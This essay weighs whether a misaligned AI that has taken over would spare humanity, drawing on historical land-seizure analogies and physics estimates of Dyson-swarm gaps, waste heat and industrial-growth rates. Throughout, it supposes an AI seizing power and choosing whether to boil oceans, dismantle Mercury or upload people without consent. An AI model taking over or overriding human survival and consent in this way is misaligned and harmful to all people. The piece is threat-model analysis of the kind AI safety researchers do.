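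To test this, they classed land as "ceded" if the tribe had apparently agreed and been paid, and as "taken" if the government had acted alone, failed to ratify the treaty or ignored open opposition. After 1895, claims on taken land were 8.4 percentage points more likely to be homesteads rather than cash purchases, compared with an average homestead share of about 78%. In Montana, 84% of the land that officials had designated for larger homesteads by 1912 was taken land.

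The pattern fits the theory, but it may have a simpler cause. Cash buyers had to pay at least $1.25 an acre. Doubts about title lowered the value of taken land, and wherever it was worth less than $1.25 an acre, only homesteaders would want it. Homesteaders would then have predominated on taken land even if officials had not considered the courts. Montana is better evidence of intent because officials chose the areas there. However, the law limited them to land that was impractical to irrigate, and much of that may have been taken land anyway.

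A tribe that was able to resist in 1780 could also leave its descendants a legal claim to land that they couldn't have won for themselves in 1880. Carlson's profile page compares North America with Australia, where the British recognised no Aboriginal property in land and the courts took two hundred years to overturn that. In North America, many tribes had settled farms and European weapons. The British, and later the United States, recognised their claim to the land, and tribal governments still rest on that recognition. With only two cases to compare, it is hard to know how much the weapons contributed.

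A society with strong property law for its own members can still take an enclave's land. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022) argue in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that settlers' property rights became stronger while Indigenous property rights became weaker.

### The recovery after 1934

Indian land has grown slightly since 1934, from 48 million acres by Gunn's count to about 56 million now held in trust for tribes and individuals, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs. The gain is about 9% of the 90 million acres lost, or half that if the higher 1934 count of 52 million acres is right.

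The Indian Reorganization Act, which ended allotment, also allowed the government to buy land for tribes and to return surplus land that had never sold. Leonard and colleagues find that where a tribe adopted the act, the tribe's share of reservation land is now about 36 percentage points higher than elsewhere, after adjusting for land quality and location. Tribes chose whether to adopt it, so those that did may have differed in other ways. Settlers had turned down the unsold surplus, so outsiders lost very little when it was returned. They also lost very little when the Army Corps returned grassland at Fort Berthold.

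Congress stopped allotment in 1934 partly because the powerful now put more value on restraint (V). The Meriam Report, a critical survey of Indian policy, had concluded in 1928 that allotment failed to reduce poverty or turn Indians into farmers. The Indian bureau may also have had a selfish motive. The economist Fred McChesney argues that keeping land in trust preserved the bureau's work. If so, the tribes had gained an ally that needed their land to stay Indian. But R had fallen too. Farm prices had collapsed in the Depression, and homesteading practically ended in the same year as allotment. Congress therefore gave up little by making its 1934 promise, and a decade later it approved the dams.

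The ban on sales kept the remaining plots in Indian hands. Without it, many owners would no longer have their land, but the land would be worth more. Owners can't easily borrow against trust land or combine it into larger farms, and the average plot now has 13 owners. Dippel and colleagues compared trust plots with full-title plots in the same small areas and found that the share of land under crops was about 4 percentage points lower on the trust plots. They estimate that full title would add between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (2024), a later version of the study, reports 35% more cultivated land on full-title plots.

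### Valuable land that tribes kept

Some enclaves survived even though their land became very valuable. The Agua Caliente reservation in California is a checkerboard of square-mile blocks in and around the desert resort city of Palm Springs. The government had given the alternate blocks to a railroad. Leonard and colleagues cite a study by Randall Akee, which found that the tribe's trust land rose in value once the law allowed long leases to outsiders, because developers could then build on it without owning it.

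This suggests refining the condition so that R is what outsiders would gain by taking the land compared with their next best option. They can often rent instead. If a hotel company can lease a site for fifty years, taking it would save the company only the rent.

The Osage in Oklahoma kept their oil, which was worth far more. They had an unusually strong title to their reservation because they had bought it from the Cherokee in the 1870s with money from the sale of their land in Kansas. Companies were already producing oil there when Congress passed the Osage Allotment Act in 1906. The act divided the surface among 2,229 members of the tribe and left no surplus for settlers. It kept the minerals in common ownership and gave each member an equal share of the income, known as a headright. Oil companies could get the oil by leasing drilling rights from the tribe and paying royalties, so they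 didn't need to break its title.

In 1923 the tribe took in more than $30 million. By then outsiders seeking this wealth had largely turned from the oil to the Osage who received the payments. Under a 1921 law, Osage whom officials had not declared competent could draw only a limited allowance, and local courts appointed guardians, often white businessmen and lawyers, to manage their money. Some guardians stole from them or steered their spending to friends' shops. Outsiders could also inherit headrights, which gave them a motive for murder. At least two dozen Osage died in the killings of the early 1920s. In 1925 Congress barred non-Osage from inheriting headrights from anyone of at least half Osage ancestry. In 2011 the federal government paid the tribe $380 million to settle claims that it had mismanaged the tribe's money and minerals.

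The tribe still owns the mineral title, but in the 1920s a large part of the income from it went to other people, and some of the owners were killed for their share. A count of acres and deeds would miss these losses. Even if an enclave survives legally, it matters who controls the income and whether individual members can defend themselves.

Fort Berthold has had a milder version of this problem. Oil companies drilled heavily there between 2005 and 2015, but Leonard and Parker found that scattered and divided ownership substantially reduced the reservation's earnings. The loss came mostly from the way allotment had cut up the land decades earlier.

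### Parks and other protected areas

Governments also set land aside for wildlife, which is even less able to defend it than a tribe is. In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019) counted 3,749 cases between 1892 and 2018, across 73 countries, in which governments shrank a protected area, abolished it or loosened its rules. Of the 3,015 cases with a known cause, 62% served industrial-scale activity such as mining, roads, dams, logging and large farms. Another 28% involved local people's land claims or subsistence.

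In the Amazon countries, where the search was systematic, the industrial share was 83%. Brazil changed many of its protections to allow hydropower dams. Colombia and Peru passed national laws that opened several protected areas at once to mining, farming and infrastructure.

The 62% shows what governments wanted the land for, but not how likely a park with copper under it is to lose protection. Estimating that would also require counting the parks that have copper and are still intact. The number of changes can mislead too, because 186 of the 269 in the United States came from one 2016 regulation that provisionally let tribes gather plants in national parks if this did no significant ecological harm.

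Area gives a better idea of how often protection fails. Protected areas covered about 20 million square kilometres, nearly 15% of the world's land. The changes removed all protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, or roughly 3% of that area, and governments loosened the rules on about three times as much. These totals are too low because many countries' legal records are hard to get, but the loss is still far less than the two-thirds of their land that tribes lost under allotment.

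Parks have some advantages that reservations lacked. Often nobody wanted the land much. Farrell and colleagues note that settlers saw many of the future federal lands as empty and of little economic value. Parks also have supporters who vote, while Congress didn't make all American Indians citizens until 1924. But opponents of drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge had to win every time, because the oil companies' allies could try again after each defeat. The opponents defeated 114 proposals over thirty years before Congress approved oil and gas development there in 2017.

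Governments later reversed 24% of the changes worldwide and 67% of those in the Amazon countries, a much better record than for reservation land. Protections are easier to restore when nobody has moved in, which fits Allen and Leonard's argument about homesteaders. But restoring protection doesn't bring back a forest that loggers have already cleared.

Newer work reports similar figures. *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement in Cambodia* (2023) counts more than 4,200 changes in 74 countries, 61% of them for industrial-scale activity. A more recent comment article in Nature Ecology & Evolution reuses the 3,749 changes, and Imperial College London's *Imperial study highlights overlooked crisis of conservation abandonment* puts the industrial share at two-thirds. The article also adds a category that legal records miss, which includes "paper parks" that exist on record but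 get no real protection, according to Down To Earth's *Conservation abandonment threatens global biodiversity goals, study warns*. As with the Osage title, a park can stay legally intact while most of its value goes to others.

### How much R, K and V each explain

R predicts fairly well which reservation the government would open next, but it is less reliable for predicting whether the government would open reservations at all, because R was rising while K was falling and these studies can't fully separate their effects. The studies do rule out the idea that officials compared the value of each piece of land with some fixed price and took whatever exceeded it, because officials allotted plenty of poor land and tribes kept some extremely valuable land.

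None of the land studies measures V directly. The best evidence comes from votes. In 1830 Congress authorised the removal of the southeastern tribes by a margin of five, so three members changing sides would have stopped it. The tribes had sympathetic allies, especially among representatives from the Northeast, but they lost to people with a stake in the land. In Carlson's analysis, support for removal came mainly from Andrew Jackson's followers and from slaveholders who wanted more influence for the slave states.

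Enclaves that held usually had help from inside the stronger society. Tribes relied on courts that recognised old claims and a bureau that wanted to keep its trust land, and parks had voters willing to fight a drilling bill for thirty years. The Osage and the Agua Caliente also had tenants who could profit from the land without taking title to it. After an AI takeover, only other AIs could provide this kind of help.

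## What it would cost to leave Earth its sunlight

Earth's sunlight might be more useful than its land to an AI economy in space. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and nearly all of that light misses every planet. A Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would catch it. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who first wrote of a "spherical shell". According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), Dyson knew that a solid shell would be very unstable and explained in 1960 that he meant a swarm.

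It isn't obvious that an AI would want so much energy. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that an AI with many goals would have a reason to enclose the whole Sun if a little more energy would always advance even one of them. Computing could be such a goal. Building reactors on Earth instead would soon be limited by waste heat. A swarm could also grow without anyone planning a complete one. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres*, compares this to a forest whose canopy gradually closes.

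Present-day projects are tiny by comparison. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes a 150-kilowatt solar-powered satellite for running AI. It would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ of these satellites to match the Sun's output. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) examines launch costs, cooling and other obstacles to computing in orbit.

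### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known construction plan comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to know how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, and they needed a power source for the launches. They use what they call exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve, without predicting that anyone will carry out the plan. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task.

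The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up material and throw it into space, where other machines turn it into collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the digging speeds up. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- collectors deliver a third of the energy they intercept
- a tenth of the delivered energy goes into lifting material
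- half of the planet's material is usable
- each batch takes five years to become working collectors

Half of Mercury, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre. That is as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, which is more than enough.

On these assumptions, the machines finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, and they remove most of it in the last four years. People on Earth would notice very little before Mercury was gone, because each batch takes five years to process and the material from those last four years would not yet be blocking any light.

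The energy figures are consistent with this. Lifting all of Mercury takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, so the collectors must deliver ten times that. To do so over four years, while losing two-thirds of the energy along the way, they would have to intercept about 4 × 10²³ watts on average, which is only a thousandth of the Sun's output. Earth's sunlight would stay close to normal for about three decades, and then nearly all of it would disappear within about five years.

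The schedule doesn't adequately account for heat. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman calculates that if the Sun's whole output went to Mercury and became heat there, the surface would reach about 97,000 K. The most heat-resistant material melts at around 4,000 K. Keeping the machinery from melting could add anywhere from decades to millennia to the schedule.

On the other hand, the swarm may need very little of Mercury. One answer in *What are efficient Dyson spheres probably made of?* proposes sails of aluminium film, 100 nanometres thick, that hover on the pressure of sunlight instead of orbiting. Enough film to cover the same sphere would weigh about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, a thirty-thousandth of Mercury's mass, though supports and power equipment would add to that. Mining so little would produce far less heat. The 31-year figure could therefore be too high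 or too low. The late rush is more dependable, because an operation that keeps doubling does most of its mining near the end.

### How large the gap would have to be

An AI that wanted to spare Earth would have to give up at least the light that Earth receives. Earth blocks sunlight like a disc with a radius of 6,370 kilometres. At Earth's distance of 149.6 million kilometres, the Sun's light has spread over a whole sphere, so Earth's share is

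π × 6,370² ÷ (4π × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 2.2 billion. This is Yudkowsky's figure, and If Anyone Builds It's *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* uses the same ratio. It comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

If the Sun were a point, a gap covering that share of the swarm would be enough. At Mercury's distance, the gap would have a radius of about 2,500 kilometres. It would have to follow Earth around the Sun. Otherwise the AI would have to leave a band covering about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm permanently open along Earth's whole path.

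But the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and light reaches Earth from every part of its disc. Through a hole 2,500 kilometres in radius, people would see only about a 30,000th of that disc, and Earth would get the same fraction of its normal sunlight.

The size of the gap for a full-sized Sun follows from the shape of the beam. The light travelling from the Sun to Earth fills a tapering cone, with a radius of 696,000 kilometres at the Sun and 6,370 at Earth. Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 57.9 million kilometres, which is 0.387 of the way to Earth. The beam's radius there is

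696,000 × 0.613 + 6,370 × 0.387 ≈ 429,000 km

A round gap of that size takes up this share of the sphere:

π × 429,000² ÷ (4π × 57,900,000²) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

A permanent band has to be twice the beam's radius in height and run all the way around the Sun. Its share is

(2 × 429,000) × (2π × 57,900,000) ÷ (4π × 57,900,000²) ≈ 0.0074

or about 0.7%. The same steps for other distances give very different costs:

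| Distance of the swarm from the Sun | Gap that follows Earth | Permanent band |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million km | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2% |
| 57.9 million km (Mercury) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74% |
| Just inside Earth's orbit | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.004% |

Sparing Earth means giving up the most sunlight when the swarm is close to the Sun, but Wright finds that very small, hot swarms generally make the best use of material. In Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, a gap at Mercury's distance would cost about $2.3 million instead of $77, and a permanent band nearly $1.3 billion.

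Every orbit around the Sun either lies in the plane of Earth's orbit or crosses it twice per circuit, so ordinary orbiting collectors can't stay out of a permanent band around that plane, though hovering sails could. A gap that moves with Earth is awkward because, as *If Anyone Builds It* notes, collectors nearer the Sun travel faster than Earth and keep overtaking it. At Mercury's distance, each collector would take about five to seven hours to cross the gap. It would have to steer around the gap or turn edge-on to the Sun while crossing, so that it cast almost no shadow.

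The AI could recover much of the lost light. Only about a 30,000th of the light passing through the moving gap would hit Earth, and collectors further out could catch the rest. They would be less productive, because light spreads out as it travels. Collectors near Earth's orbit would need about a tenth of the main swarm's area to catch the 0.7% of sunlight that escapes through a permanent band.

An AI could also close the swarm completely and light Earth some other way. A comment in *on eating the sun* suggests that an artificial system could imitate the Sun using less than a billionth of its output. That is slightly too low if lamps have to replace all of Earth's sunlight, which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. If collectors deliver a third of what they intercept, the lamps would need at least three times that share, or 1.4 billionths. The share would be smaller if the lamps left out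 wavelengths that Earth can do without, or if mirrors sent sunlight to Earth directly. About a billionth is therefore a reasonable estimate for an AI willing to build a special system for Earth, but it is much too low for one that simply leaves a hole in the swarm.

Even the permanent band would give up only a tiny share of the starlight available to an AI that expanded far beyond the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, 0.7% of one star's light is less than one part in 10²² of the total. Any delay to its expansion would matter much more to an AI planning on that scale. But 0.7% of the Sun's light might matter a great deal to an AI still confined to the solar system, or competing with rivals there.

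### Keeping the heat away

A gap solves only part of the problem, because the collectors also give off heat. Wright points out that a swarm must eventually emit as much energy as it absorbs, probably mostly as infrared radiation.

If a complete swarm at Mercury's distance radiated this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy from the swarm as it used to receive from the Sun. Earth would go dark and plants would die, but it wouldn't necessarily freeze. If the AI then opened a gap for the sunlight, Earth would receive both the sunlight and the swarm's heat, about twice its normal energy. A planet's absolute temperature rises roughly with the fourth root of the energy it absorbs, so Earth would warm by something like 50°C.

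The AI would therefore have to keep the infrared off Earth as well. It could help to turn the radiating surfaces edge-on to Earth, or to place a reflecting screen near Earth with a hole to let sunlight through. Seen from Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance would cover a circle about 46 degrees across, while the Sun covers half a degree. A screen 1.5 million kilometres away would need a radius of about 630,000 kilometres to hide the swarm. The screen's area would be roughly 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's, so it would add a burden of about the same order as the moving gap. Machines would also have to hold it in position indefinitely.

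The AI could release the heat away from the collectors. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes collectors close to a star that send power by laser to factories elsewhere. But a surface at 255 K, about the temperature at which Earth radiates, gives off only about 240 watts per square metre. To get rid of the Sun's whole output, factories at that temperature would need more than five times the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit. Hotter factories would need less area. Either way, the AI would have to choose their positions with Earth in mind.

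An AI could avoid shading Earth by building outside Earth's orbit, but the structure would then trap heat around Earth. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied swarms made of solar cells. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, the study found that a complete swarm beyond Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140 K. Peters also considered a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. This swarm would cover 22% of the sphere at that distance, according to pv magazine.

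If output grows in proportion to coverage, a complete version of Peters's swarm would collect about 18% of the Sun's output. An AI that stopped at 22% coverage for Earth's sake would give up more than three-quarters of its potential power, far more than a billionth. A swarm inside Earth's orbit with a gap and a screen could spare Earth while giving up far less. But the AI would have to plan for Earth from the start, because protecting it after building a swarm for some other purpose could require a much larger sacrifice.

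### Cheaper ways to keep people alive

Keeping people alive takes far less energy than keeping Earth as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a figure that *If Anyone Builds It* and Yudkowsky both use. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, and Earth receives more than 200,000 times as much in sunlight.

The 800 gigawatts has to come as food, though, and plants convert sunlight inefficiently. Clamons estimates in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* that the crops, timber and grazing land people manage absorb about 22,000 gigawatts of light. Even that understates the light a farm would need, because it counts only the light plants absorb and assumes they use it as efficiently as is theoretically possible. One of the article's reviewers notes that the best plants in the best conditions turn about 1% of the light falling on them into biomass.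 At that rate, 800 gigawatts of food takes at least 80,000 gigawatts of light, and more because people discard the stalks and roots.

An AI could supply that light inside sealed habitats. Lamps and power conversion might multiply the energy needed several times, but the total would still be only about a trillionth of the Sun's output. A shelter also needs more than energy. A commenter on the MIRI essay points out that if machines are taking Earth apart, somebody has to manufacture and maintain the air, food and protected environment that the planet now provides. An AI that cared enough to leave a breathable planet alone might not care enough to build a replacement, even if the replacement used less energy.

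An upload, a working copy of a person's mind that runs on a computer, would not need food or air. Nobody yet knows how to make one. Armstrong and Sandberg take 100 terabytes as a reasonable estimate for the connections in a human brain. They describe a theoretical way to store data in diamond, using two kinds of carbon atom to represent ones and zeros. At that density, the data for 8 billion people would fit in about 130 grams of diamond. Running the minds would also take energy, and the amount would depend on the computers and how closely they had to imitate a brain.

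In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt ranks the three options by cost but gives no separate figure for shelters.

| What the AI preserves | Energy needed | Share of the Sun's output | Greenblatt's cost, as a share of reachable resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth intact | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Probably less than a billionth |
| People in shelters | At least 8 × 10¹³ watts of light for crops | At least 2 × 10⁻¹³ | Between the other two |
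| People as uploads | Depends on the computers | Unknown | About a trillionth, possibly less |

The last two columns measure different things, and their values are similar partly by coincidence. A trillionth of the stars in four billion galaxies would be hundreds of millions of stars, and nobody thinks 8 billion uploads need that much power. Greenblatt's costs come mainly from slowing the AI's expansion, so a more efficient lamp or a better-placed gap would barely change them.

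The options that use fewer resources may not be good for people who want to stay on Earth. Greenblatt says that an AI with an extremely small motivation to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and put people in a shelter. It might also scan their brains to upload them. He counts an upload as survival only if the person consents or would accept it on reflection, but an AI might use a looser standard.

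The United States faced a similar choice when it moved tribes to land that settlers didn't yet want. Moving people lets the stronger party keep them alive and still take what they had. If shelters are available, the AI's gain from taking Earth (R) is what it saves by moving everyone off the planet. Caring only that people survive would not be enough to make the AI leave Earth alone, so the value it puts on restraint (V) would have to include some value for Earth itself or for people's wish to remain there.

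## How much industry Earth can bear, and what stopping there would cost in time

An AI economy would need a large industrial base before it could build a Dyson swarm, and it would probably build most of that base on Earth, where the mines, factories and power plants already are. Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more plausible and much more important danger to people than the swarm. Greenblatt lists boiling oceans among the ways industrial growth could kill everyone.

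An AI could avoid some by-products, for instance by leaving coal in the ground and containing its toxic waste. But nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, so even a perfectly clean economy can grow only so large on Earth before people can no longer live there.

### The heat budget

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how long a planet stays habitable if its inhabitants keep using more energy. They start from the fact that a planet at a steady temperature radiates as much energy as it takes in:

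S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction that Earth reflects, about 0.3. Q is waste heat per square metre, averaged over the globe. T is the average surface temperature, about 288 K or 15°C. On the right, σ is a physical constant and τ allows for the greenhouse effect. The 4 is there because Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc of sunlight it catches. With these numbers, Earth absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre.

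Because T is raised to the fourth power, 1% more heat raises the temperature by only about a quarter of 1%. That quarter cancels the 4, so for small amounts of waste heat

ΔT/T ≈ Q / (S(1 − A))

where ΔT is the warming. People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, which comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. The warming is therefore 288 × 0.04 ÷ 952, or about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

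Waste heat matters only if energy use grows enormously. The approximation overstates large amounts of warming, so these figures come from the full equation:

| Warming | Waste heat (watts per m²) | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings from today | Why this level matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 3.3 | 80 | 6.4 | Slightly more heat than today's added greenhouse gases trap |
| 6 K | 20 | 500 | 9.0 | Rapid warming of this size might cause a global collapse of biodiversity |
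| 10 K | 35 | 900 | 9.8 | Similar to the temperature change in a couple of past mass extinctions |
| 12 K | 42 | 1,100 | 10.0 | Heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for people |
| 42 K | 172 | 4,300 | 12.1 | Earth could start losing much of its water |
| 85 K | 432 | 11,000 | 13.4 | The average surface temperature reaches 100°C |

Earth would probably reach each temperature sooner than this, because the equation leaves out feedbacks such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. For a projected 1.2 watts per square metre over the United States and western Europe in 2100, the equation gives about 0.36 K of warming, while the climate simulations that Balbi and Lingam cite give 0.44 to 0.54 K.

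Errors like this have a limited effect because energy use grows by doubling. If the true warming were three times as large, the economy would reach 10 K of warming only about 1.7 doublings earlier. Doing the same work with a tenth of the waste heat would allow 3.3 more doublings. Neither changes the basic result that energy use can double perhaps six more times before the added heat becomes a serious climate problem, and roughly ten times before Earth becomes very dangerous for people.

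### Solar power and sunshades

The source of the energy also matters. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that heat will become the main limit on AI's growth in the coming decades. They consider solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because these only redirect energy that Earth already receives, whereas fossil fuels and nuclear reactors release heat from energy that would otherwise stay stored in the fuel.

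This is a little too generous to solar power. A panel is usually designed to reflect as little light as possible, so it absorbs some sunlight that Earth would have sent back to space. Balbi and Lingam put the extra heat at

Q = P × (A − a) / (1 − a)

where P is the power the panels supply and a is the fraction of light they reflect. Perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power. A fusion or fission plant adds at least a full watt.

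Real equipment adds more heat in both cases. A black panel that converts a quarter of its light must absorb four joules to deliver one joule of electricity. Earth would otherwise have reflected 1.2 of those four, so the panel adds those 1.2 joules as heat. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat releases three joules for every joule of electricity. Solar power still adds less heat than nuclear, by a factor of two or three.

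Solar power also takes up space. By the same formula, perfectly black panels could cover about a third of Earth's surface before warming it by 10 K, but land makes up only 29% of the surface. An AI economy that ran on ground-based solar power would therefore use up all the land, including people's farms, before it reached that limit. Collectors in orbit would spare the land, but all the power they beamed down would add new heat to Earth.

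An AI could also enlarge the heat budget by shading Earth. To cancel the 35 watts per square metre that cause 10 K of warming, a sunshade would have to block about 15% of sunlight, which would also reduce the light reaching crops. Blocking all sunlight would leave Earth dark and offset only 238 watts per square metre. That is about 6,000 times today's energy use, but less than three doublings beyond the level that causes 10 K of warming.

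### How fast the doublings could come

Energy use has grown by about 2% a year in the industrial era. At that rate, warming would reach 10 K in about 340 years, and people would have plenty of time to change course. But full automation could make energy use grow much faster.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how much faster industry could grow. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict, to within a couple of percentage points, how much steel the United States would need in 1950.

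Suppose one industry has $100 of machines and buildings, which produce $80 of new equipment a year after paying for materials and power, while $10 of old equipment wears out. If nobody consumes anything and new machines start work immediately, the stock grows at a continuously compounded rate of 70% a year and doubles in about a year. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this calculation for many industries at once, finding the mix that lets the whole economy grow fastest. Binder applies it to 402 industries in the 2017 tables, adding robots and computer chips to replace the workers, and finds that output doubles roughly every year.

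Today's economy can't do this because it runs out of workers. A second factory is of little use if nobody is available to staff it, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could build their own workers, it would make sense to reinvest far more. The robots would be a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that works nonstop in place of a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

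The result holds up fairly well when Binder changes the assumptions. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely affects it. With construction delays, doubling still takes well under two years. An economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months, and one that gives up fossil fuels takes closer to two years than one. These estimates use existing production methods, which include a lot that robots don't need, such as the workers' lunches, driver cabs and payroll systems listed in Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

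Growth would start more slowly because few autonomous robots exist today. The series models this with a simple equation. Let g be the automated sector's growth rate, s the share of the existing economy's output that people invest in it each year, and k the value of capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. If the automated sector starts from nothing, it becomes as large as the existing economy after

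t = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

years. For example, with g at 0.69, which means doubling every year, k at 3 and s at a tenth, t is about four and a half years. Binder's more detailed model gives a similar picture, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two. The slow start therefore adds about four years to a schedule based on annual doubling.

### The case for faster growth

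Binder assumes that technology does not improve. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar drop that assumption in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines build almost anything physically possible.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate an initial doubling time of about a year for the second stage. American manufacturers produce a little less than half the value of their physical capital each year, so they could reproduce that capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten that time.

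Costs also fall with experience, as Davidson and Hadshar note. In many industries, a product's cost halves after production has doubled one to five times, and for the economy as a whole it takes about three doublings. If robots cost half as much to make, their numbers can grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. They point out that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that self-copying machines with brains can multiply that fast.

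Davidson and Hadshar's shortest projections depend on their starting point, the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots made so far. Growing from there to 10¹⁴ robots, the number that 5% of Earth's sunlight could power at 100 watts each, takes about 30 doublings, enough for costs to fall very far. But 5% of Earth's sunlight is only about 500 times today's energy use, so industry as a whole would double just nine times. If learning depends on the size of the whole industrial base, much less of it remains. They acknowledge part of this problem when they warn that factories and other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold back growth.

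A middle case starts with annual doubling and lets the growth rate double after every three doublings of output. The doubling time would then be about five weeks when waste heat reached the 10 K level. The table shows how long each pace would take, assuming that waste heat grows in step with output and leaving out the slow start:

| Pace of growth | Years to 1 K | Years to 10 K | Years to a 100°C average |
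|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year, as in the industrial era | 220 | 340 | 470 |
| Doubling every two years | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| Doubling every year | 6.4 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Starting at one year and accelerating | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

### Objections to explosive growth

Many economists expect AI to do far less. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which AI gradually takes over tasks, and find that the acceleration raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. They attribute this to "weak links". If production needs every task, the slow tasks that people still do limit total output. They describe the numbers as very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation would spread.

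Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could move to the ones that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and he expects AI to have taken over the last tasks by then. Moving workers would not by itself bring an AI economy anywhere near the heat limit, because 20-fold growth is only 4.3 doublings and warming Earth by 1 K takes more than six. The danger from heat therefore depends on automation eventually becoming complete or very nearly so.

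If it does, economists are much less sceptical. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews a range of growth models and concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even without automating research. So Jones and Tonetti's result is mainly evidence about how long full automation might take. While the economy still depended on human workers, whoever ran it would also have a selfish reason to keep them alive.

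Raw materials are another possible limit. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objects that this small share can hide a shortage of something essential. Electronics need gold, for example, and the commenter estimates that extracting as much gold and silver from common rock as miners produce today would cost more than the entire economy. Manufacturers would use less gold as its price rose, but Binder's tables can't show how well the substitutes would work. Ten doublings is a thousandfold increase, so something would probably run short along the way.

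Annual doubling is a calculation, not a forecast, of what existing methods could do if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested nearly everything. A misaligned AI with no interest in consumer goods is perhaps the most likely owner of such an economy.

### How long restraint would delay an AI

Balbi and Lingam describe three paths for a civilisation whose energy use is growing. It can overheat its planet, stop growing, or move its industry into space. An AI that wanted to spare Earth and keep growing would move its industry into space, and the drawback would be any delay this caused.

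Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". He adds that the delay would be hours or days under views like MIRI's, which he finds implausible. Greenblatt, in his Redwood Research notes, thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Neither shows a calculation, and Christiano says the answer depends a lot on how AI development unfolds.

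The heat budget gives a rough way to check them. An AI that ignored people could keep expanding on Earth only until its machines overheated. Suppose they have to stop when the average surface temperature reaches 100°C. The AI would then gain at most 3.6 doublings of industry beyond the 10 K level before it had to move its growth into space anyway. If industry grows as fast in space as on Earth once it gets going, restraint would delay the AI by at most the time those doublings take.

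At one doubling a year, this is 3.6 years. In the accelerating case, it is about three months. It falls below a month only if industry is doubling roughly every week by then. Christiano and Greenblatt's guesses of about a month therefore fit best with very fast growth, or with an AI that loses little by moving early.

An AI might well lose little time by stopping industrial growth on Earth. It could start building in space long before Earth reached its limit, and it wouldn't have to ship a whole economy there, since a small seed like the one in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan could grow by itself. If space industry were already growing at full speed when industry on Earth stopped growing, there might be almost no delay.

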